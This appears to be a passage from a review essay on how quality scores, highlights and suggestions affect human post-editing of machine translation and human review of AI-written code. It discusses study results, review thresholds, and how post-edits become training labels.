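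For such a system, the classifier would pass about 420 to 530 of every 1,000 sentences, including 42 to 53 faulty ones. If each check takes 20 seconds and always succeeds, skipping the passed sentences saves time only when the average missed error wastes less than 200 seconds. The worked example assumes 600 seconds, so a reviewer should check them all.

A quality estimation (QE) threshold set for one job can't simply be reused for another. Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues (2021) studied the trade-off between speed, cost and quality in *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow*, and used QE scores to look for thresholds that suit each use case and target language.

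Garland and Berger explain how a provider can set a cut-off for review. The provider takes a representative sample, has people mark which segments contain errors, and sorts the segments from the worst score to the best. If the budget covers reviewing 30% of segments, the provider can use the errors in the other 70% of the sample to estimate how many will remain. If the client accepts at most two faulty segments per hundred, the provider moves the cut-off down the list until no more than that number of faulty segments lie below it.

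In the ten-segment illustration, six segments contain errors. Reviewing the six segments with the worst scores would catch only three of the faulty ones. One faulty segment has a perfect score of 100, so the provider would have to review all ten segments to catch every error.

This method assumes that reviewers correct every error they are sent, but the studies of edited texts show that they don't. In the worked example with 100 faulty sentences, 80 went to the reviewer and the cue missed the other 20. If the reviewer corrected only four-fifths of the 80, another 16 sentences would remain faulty, for a total of 36.

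TAUS's *Quality estimation a smart filter for cost effective translation workflows* gives a cost saving of 70–90% for QE combined with editing by a language model. This is a vendor's figure for an imagined online shop with a million words to translate, not a measurement from a real project. Part of the saving comes from the language model's editing, so even a measured saving of this size would not show how much QE contributed.

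Skipping post-editing does not always make the text worse. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, the final reviewers changed one system's raw output less than they changed some texts that professionals had already post-edited. This is a reason to test whether post-editing is worthwhile for a strong system, although the number of changes doesn't show how many errors each text contained.

### When edits become training labels

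Post-editing also produces training data for QE systems. Each edited sentence pairs a machine translation with a professional's revision, at no extra cost to the developer. But if a reviewer changes an acceptable "begins" to "starts", the record looks like a correction. An estimator trained on it may learn to score "begins" lower. It could then flag acceptable text and lead another reviewer to make the same change, which would become a new training label.

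Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, used post-edits in this way to adapt CometKiwi to the work of the translation company LILT, which includes technical documents and text for user interfaces. They derived two kinds of label from the edits. One was a preference pair, in which the edited version should score higher than the machine's version by at least a set margin. Training reduces this penalty:

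penalty = max(0, margin − (score of edited version − score of machine version))

The margin was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If "begins" and "starts" both score 0.85, the penalty is 0.02, and training pushes the two scores apart. The target gap is the same for "Thursday" and "Tuesday", so these labels don't distinguish a stylistic edit from the correction of a critical error.

The other kind of label was a score for the machine translation, based on how many short runs of letters and words it shared with the edited version. Replacing "begins" lowers this score more than replacing "Thursday", because "Thursday" has more letters in common with its replacement. Errors in numbers, web addresses and items marked as not to be translated are serious but change few characters, so the researchers deducted a further 20 points out of 100 when the editor had corrected one, though this deduction would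 not apply to a wrong weekday.

Hämmerl and colleagues adjusted the scores within each client project so that translations would not look worse because one project's editors changed more than another's. This evens out differences in strictness but leaves preferences for particular words in the data, and the researchers did not filter out preferential edits. They acknowledge that the edits may be noisy, especially because clients have different style preferences.

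They also checked how subjective the edits were. German-speaking language technology practitioners scored different versions of 317 English segments translated into German. The final human version beat the raw machine translation in 61% of comparisons, lost in 14% and tied in the rest. If the training pairs were similar, an estimator whose scores matched the practitioners' exactly, with ties broken at random, would agree with the editors on only about 74% of pairs. To do better, it would have to learn the editors' preferences.

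Before training, CometKiwi scored the edited version higher in 53% of the company's pairs, hardly better than guessing. Training on both kinds of label raised this to 60%, and training on preference pairs alone raised it to 67%. But training on preference pairs alone also weakened the correlation between CometKiwi's scores and professional annotators' scores on a separate set of translations, with Kendall's tau falling from 0.107 to 0.044. Training on both kinds of label raised it to 0.135.

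An estimator can therefore get better at predicting edits but worse at grading translations. Hämmerl and colleagues attribute the decline in grading to a side effect of the preference pairs, which compressed all the scores into a narrow range, so the decline is not direct evidence that preferential edits harmed the grading.

Under-editing distorts the labels too. If a reviewer overlooks the mistaken "Thursday", the machine translation matches the final text exactly and is labelled perfect. Routing could make this worse, because when high-scoring sentences skip review, nobody corrects the errors in them and the estimator gets no labels for the errors it missed.

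Some preferences are worth learning. If a client always wants "starts", flagging "begins" is useful in that client's texts, but not in anyone else's. To separate preferences from necessary edits, a developer could ask a second person to mark the necessary ones, or use only changes that several editors made independently. Either method gives up some of the advantage of free labels. Hämmerl and colleagues trained on existing edits and did not study how reviewers responded to the new scores, so their results can't show whether the cycle of flags and edits gets worse over time.

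### Logged review of AI-written code

Software companies keep detailed records of code reviews. A programmer usually submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its programmers' output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

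Over the study period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than others by the same programmer in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also received about 9% more human comments. Both results suggest that AI-written code needs more checking, but the 20% is elapsed time, which includes waiting while people do other things. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways that their size doesn't reflect, or the label may have made reviewers more careful.

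The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. An approval without comment is as hard to interpret as an unedited sentence, since it may follow a careful reading or a glance. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but programmers reverse a change only after someone has noticed a problem.

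AI-written code may get less review partly because of who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

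Automated code review also gives developers more to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 89% reported checking whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. These comments act as quality cues, and verifying them reduces any time they save. The survey relies on developers' memory, so it can't measure how long these checks take.

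### What it would take to isolate a cue's effect

Rare errors are easier to study in working projects because the projects are large. If 2% of sentences are faulty, a test text of 15 sentences will usually contain no errors, so researchers insert them. A project of 6,193 sentences would contain about 124 faulty ones. The stakes also change how people check. The French editors were preparing a text that others would translate into France's regional languages, so they researched specialised terms at length and occasionally consulted experts, whereas Liu and colleagues' students could not even use a dictionary.

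In a working project, the cue varies along with other things. Sentences with high scores usually need less editing anyway, so comparing green sentences with red ones doesn't show the effect of the colour. Comparing the months before and after a company introduces a cue has a similar problem. At He and colleagues' company, the amount of AI-written code, the workload and the use of automated review all rose over the same period.

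A provider could separate these effects without stopping normal work. Hiding the score on a random selection of sentences would show how much it changes editing. If the software logs reading, this would also show how much the score changes the time spent. In a project like the French one, the software could also hide the system names and shuffle the candidates for some sentences to show whether editors follow the text, the score or the name.

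## What reviewers say about quality cues

Translators seem keener on quality cues before using them than afterwards. In a survey published in 2017 by Joss Moorkens and Sharon O'Brien, 81% of translators wanted their software to show a confidence score for each machine-translated segment. When researchers later gave professionals such cues, many said the cues did not help.

The survey probably overstates demand. Only 231 of the 403 participants answered every section, and those who finished may have been more interested in translation software than those who gave up. Respondents were also free to imagine scores that were always right. Some may have wanted a score mainly to discard bad translations without studying them, one of the benefits Liu and colleagues expect from QE.

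The four professional translators in *The Role of Machine Translation Quality Estimation in the Post-Editing Workflow* liked the first impression the traffic-light labels gave, but a peer reviewer saw "a strong feeling against QE" in their comments. The reviewer asked why they disliked labels that had made them faster on average. Béchara and colleagues blamed the unfamiliar editing software, and suggested that the survey's respondents might also change their minds after a practical test. The reviewer thought the software was too simple to be the cause and pointed to the translators' own experience of post-editing. Some of the complaints may also have been accurate, since the labels reduced both time and typing for only two of the four.

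According to Liu and colleagues, the translators in Parra Escartín and colleagues' experiment also generally had negative opinions of QE, but the researchers did not examine why. But most users of IntelliCAT, which combines several aids, liked its quality estimates, especially for double-checking possible errors.

### Grades as a second opinion

Liu and colleagues interviewed 12 of their 31 students within two days of the task with letter grades. Eight thought the grades could improve the quality of their work, and four of those eight also felt faster. Another student reported only feeling faster, two noticed no effect, and one felt slower because she distrusted the grades.

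The students mostly said the grades improved quality, which the researchers did not measure. Only five of the 12 interviewees felt faster, although the whole group took a quarter less time per word with grades. If practice caused that saving, the students who felt no benefit from the grades may have been right. The interviews may also give too favourable a picture, because the interviewees were volunteers and the 31 students already liked post-editing, rating it 6.2 out of 7 on average.

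Several students used the grades late in the process to check whether they had overlooked an error. One compared the grade with her own assessment of the machine translation and felt more confident about whether to edit when the two matched. When a grade is used this way, the reader has already studied the sentence, so the grade can't save that work. It adds a step, and may add a second reading if the grade differs from the reader's judgement.

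That extra step can still be worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example checks all 1,000 sentences, corrects 80 of the 100 faulty ones, and then rereads every flagged sentence they left unchanged. If the cue detects the remaining errors at the same rate as the others, it flags 16 of the 20, along with 90 good sentences. Rereading all 106 takes about 35 minutes. If the reviewer again corrects 80% of the flagged errors, about 13 fewer get through, which saves just over two hours at 600 seconds per missed error.

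With the better translation system, which gets only 20 sentences wrong, the final check takes almost as long but catches only two or three errors. Those errors would have wasted about 26 minutes, so the check is no longer worth the time unless errors do more harm. It is worth even less if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the cue, as might happen with a fluent sentence that names the wrong day.

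### Highlights that translators gave little credit

Sarti and colleagues gave their translators a questionnaire after the main task. The 18 who had worked with highlights rated statements about the highlights from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the table, ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

| The highlights... | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
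| Made me more productive | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Improved the quality of my translations | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Required additional editing effort | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Influenced my editing choices | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Helped me find errors I would have missed | 3 | 1 | 14 |

But translators with highlights corrected more of the inserted critical errors than those without. Twelve of the 18 denied that the highlights had influenced their editing, although the Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without. These comparisons are between small groups of different people, so some of the translators who saw no benefit may have been right.

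The translators did not find highlights based on other professionals' edits more useful than automatic ones. These consensus highlights had an average usefulness rating of 2.0, the same as XCOMET's and below the 2.7 for highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty. Each average comes from only six people, so the differences mean little.

Van Tellingen and colleagues provide a better comparison between opinions and results, because each of their eight translators worked both with and without highlights. In interviews afterwards, the translators were much more positive about highlights that came with a suggested correction.

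| Reported benefit | Highlights only | Highlights with suggestions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked faster | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | No significant difference in speed |
| Produced better translations | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | No significant difference in overall quality |
| Found errors they might have missed | At most 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | More critical errors corrected in both conditions than in plain text |

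The translators gave suggestions most of the credit for finding errors, even though they corrected about as many critical errors with highlights alone. One translator thought suggestions had improved quality by 60% to 70% or more. The finished texts scored about 85 out of 100 on average and did not differ significantly between conditions, which rules out an improvement of that size.

Although the group as a whole did not speed up, one of the two translators who felt faster with highlights was much faster with xTower's highlights, whether or not they came with suggestions. That translator may have been right about working faster.

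### Why opinions and measurements differ

A translator who corrects a highlighted error can only guess whether they would have spotted it without the highlight. The benefit was also small for each person. In Van Tellingen and colleagues' study, translators each corrected about one more critical error in 400 words with highlights than without. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, the difference was about two errors per person over roughly 6,800 words.

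False alarms are much easier to notice than the benefit of highlights. Sarti and colleagues' translators left most of the highlighted text unchanged, and one called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Three of van Tellingen and colleagues' translators felt slower with highlights, mainly because they had to identify and delete the incorrect ones. This is good evidence that false alarms bothered translators, and the error counts show how easily they could have overlooked the benefit. But neither experiment tested whether noticing the false alarms more than the benefit caused their low opinions of the highlights.

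Sarti and colleagues suggest that the mental effort of dealing with highlights may have mattered more to translators than the errors they caught. They found that segments with more highlighted text took longer to edit. This only weakly supports their suggestion, because those segments may also have contained more problems, and only four of the 18 translators agreed that highlights required extra editing effort.

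Suggestions may have seemed more helpful than they were because their benefit is easy to see. The translator sees a better wording and inserts it with one click, but may not notice the seconds spent reading and rejecting others. Four of van Tellingen and colleagues' translators said that suggestions reduced effort, so they may also have mistaken easier work for faster work. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap between perceived and actual benefit. Backtranslation means translating the output back into the original language so that a user can compare it with the original text.

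There is little evidence that professional pride makes translators reluctant to admit that software found an error they had missed. Two of Liu and colleagues' interviewees said the grades had no effect because they firmly trusted their own judgement, but they were students, and confidence isn't the same as pride. Pride also fits poorly with the enthusiasm for suggestions, because a translator who didn't want to credit a highlight with finding an error would have even more reason not to credit software with correcting it.

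Translators have a more practical reason to be suspicious of quality cues, which could affect their pay. Parra Escartín and colleagues present QE as a way for project managers to estimate fair rates and avoid underpayment, but a client could also use a high score to justify paying less. Before the main task in Sarti and colleagues' study, one translator said post-editing was often poorly paid and another worried about losing work. Both were talking about post-editing in general, and neither experiment on highlights tested whether pay affected opinions of the cues.

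Liability could have a similar effect, since it gives translators a reason to check everything. But it better explains why someone might ignore a green label than why they would overlook the help they got from a highlight. Researchers could test either explanation by varying who is liable for a missed error, or whether the score affects the fee, and then comparing translators' opinions and behaviour.

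### What logs leave out

Self-reports are more trustworthy when people describe their own experience than when they estimate an effect. In Van Tellingen and colleagues' study, translators rated suggestions as more useful on the texts where they had accepted more of them (a correlation of 0.67). Their opinions reflected how they had worked, even though their impression of speed did not match the average. People can still misreport their behaviour. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have done so when they claimed to use sources far more often than they clicked on them.

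When van Tellingen and colleagues asked translators about error highlights in interviews, three called them distracting, two said they disrupted their work, and two mentioned extra manual effort. Two others liked them as an additional layer of support or a safety net.

Some translators in Sarti and colleagues' study said the highlights had missed errors, so they ignored the highlights and focused on checking every sentence. Their edits alone would not reveal this decision. Their explanations also show that reviewers can notice when a cue misses errors if they keep reading unmarked text.

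Cues can also affect reviewers' confidence. Three of van Tellingen and colleagues' translators felt more confident with highlights, but three others weren't sure whether they felt more or less confident, because the highlights had made them question their own knowledge, particularly in news texts on unfamiliar topics. Five felt more confident with suggestions, which make a false alarm easier to dismiss. A translator who sees only a highlight and can't find the problem may start to doubt a correct sentence.

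Lower confidence can be useful if it leads a translator to look up a medical term that turns out to be wrong, but the check is unnecessary if the term was right.

The translators in Van Tellingen and colleagues' study were generally willing to use the aids but wanted to choose which ones they saw and to switch them on and off. YiCAT already lets translators hide its grades, and Sarti and colleagues' software had a button that removed all the highlights from a segment. Such controls would let people avoid distractions, but people might also switch off highlights that were helping them in ways they hadn't noticed.

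A translator could keep the highlights off for the first reading and switch them on for a final check, as some of Liu and colleagues' students did with grades. This would avoid interruptions during editing but require a second look at the flagged text. Software companies that offer this choice shouldn't judge a cue by comparing people who use it with people who don't, because those who leave it on may be the ones who already work well with it.
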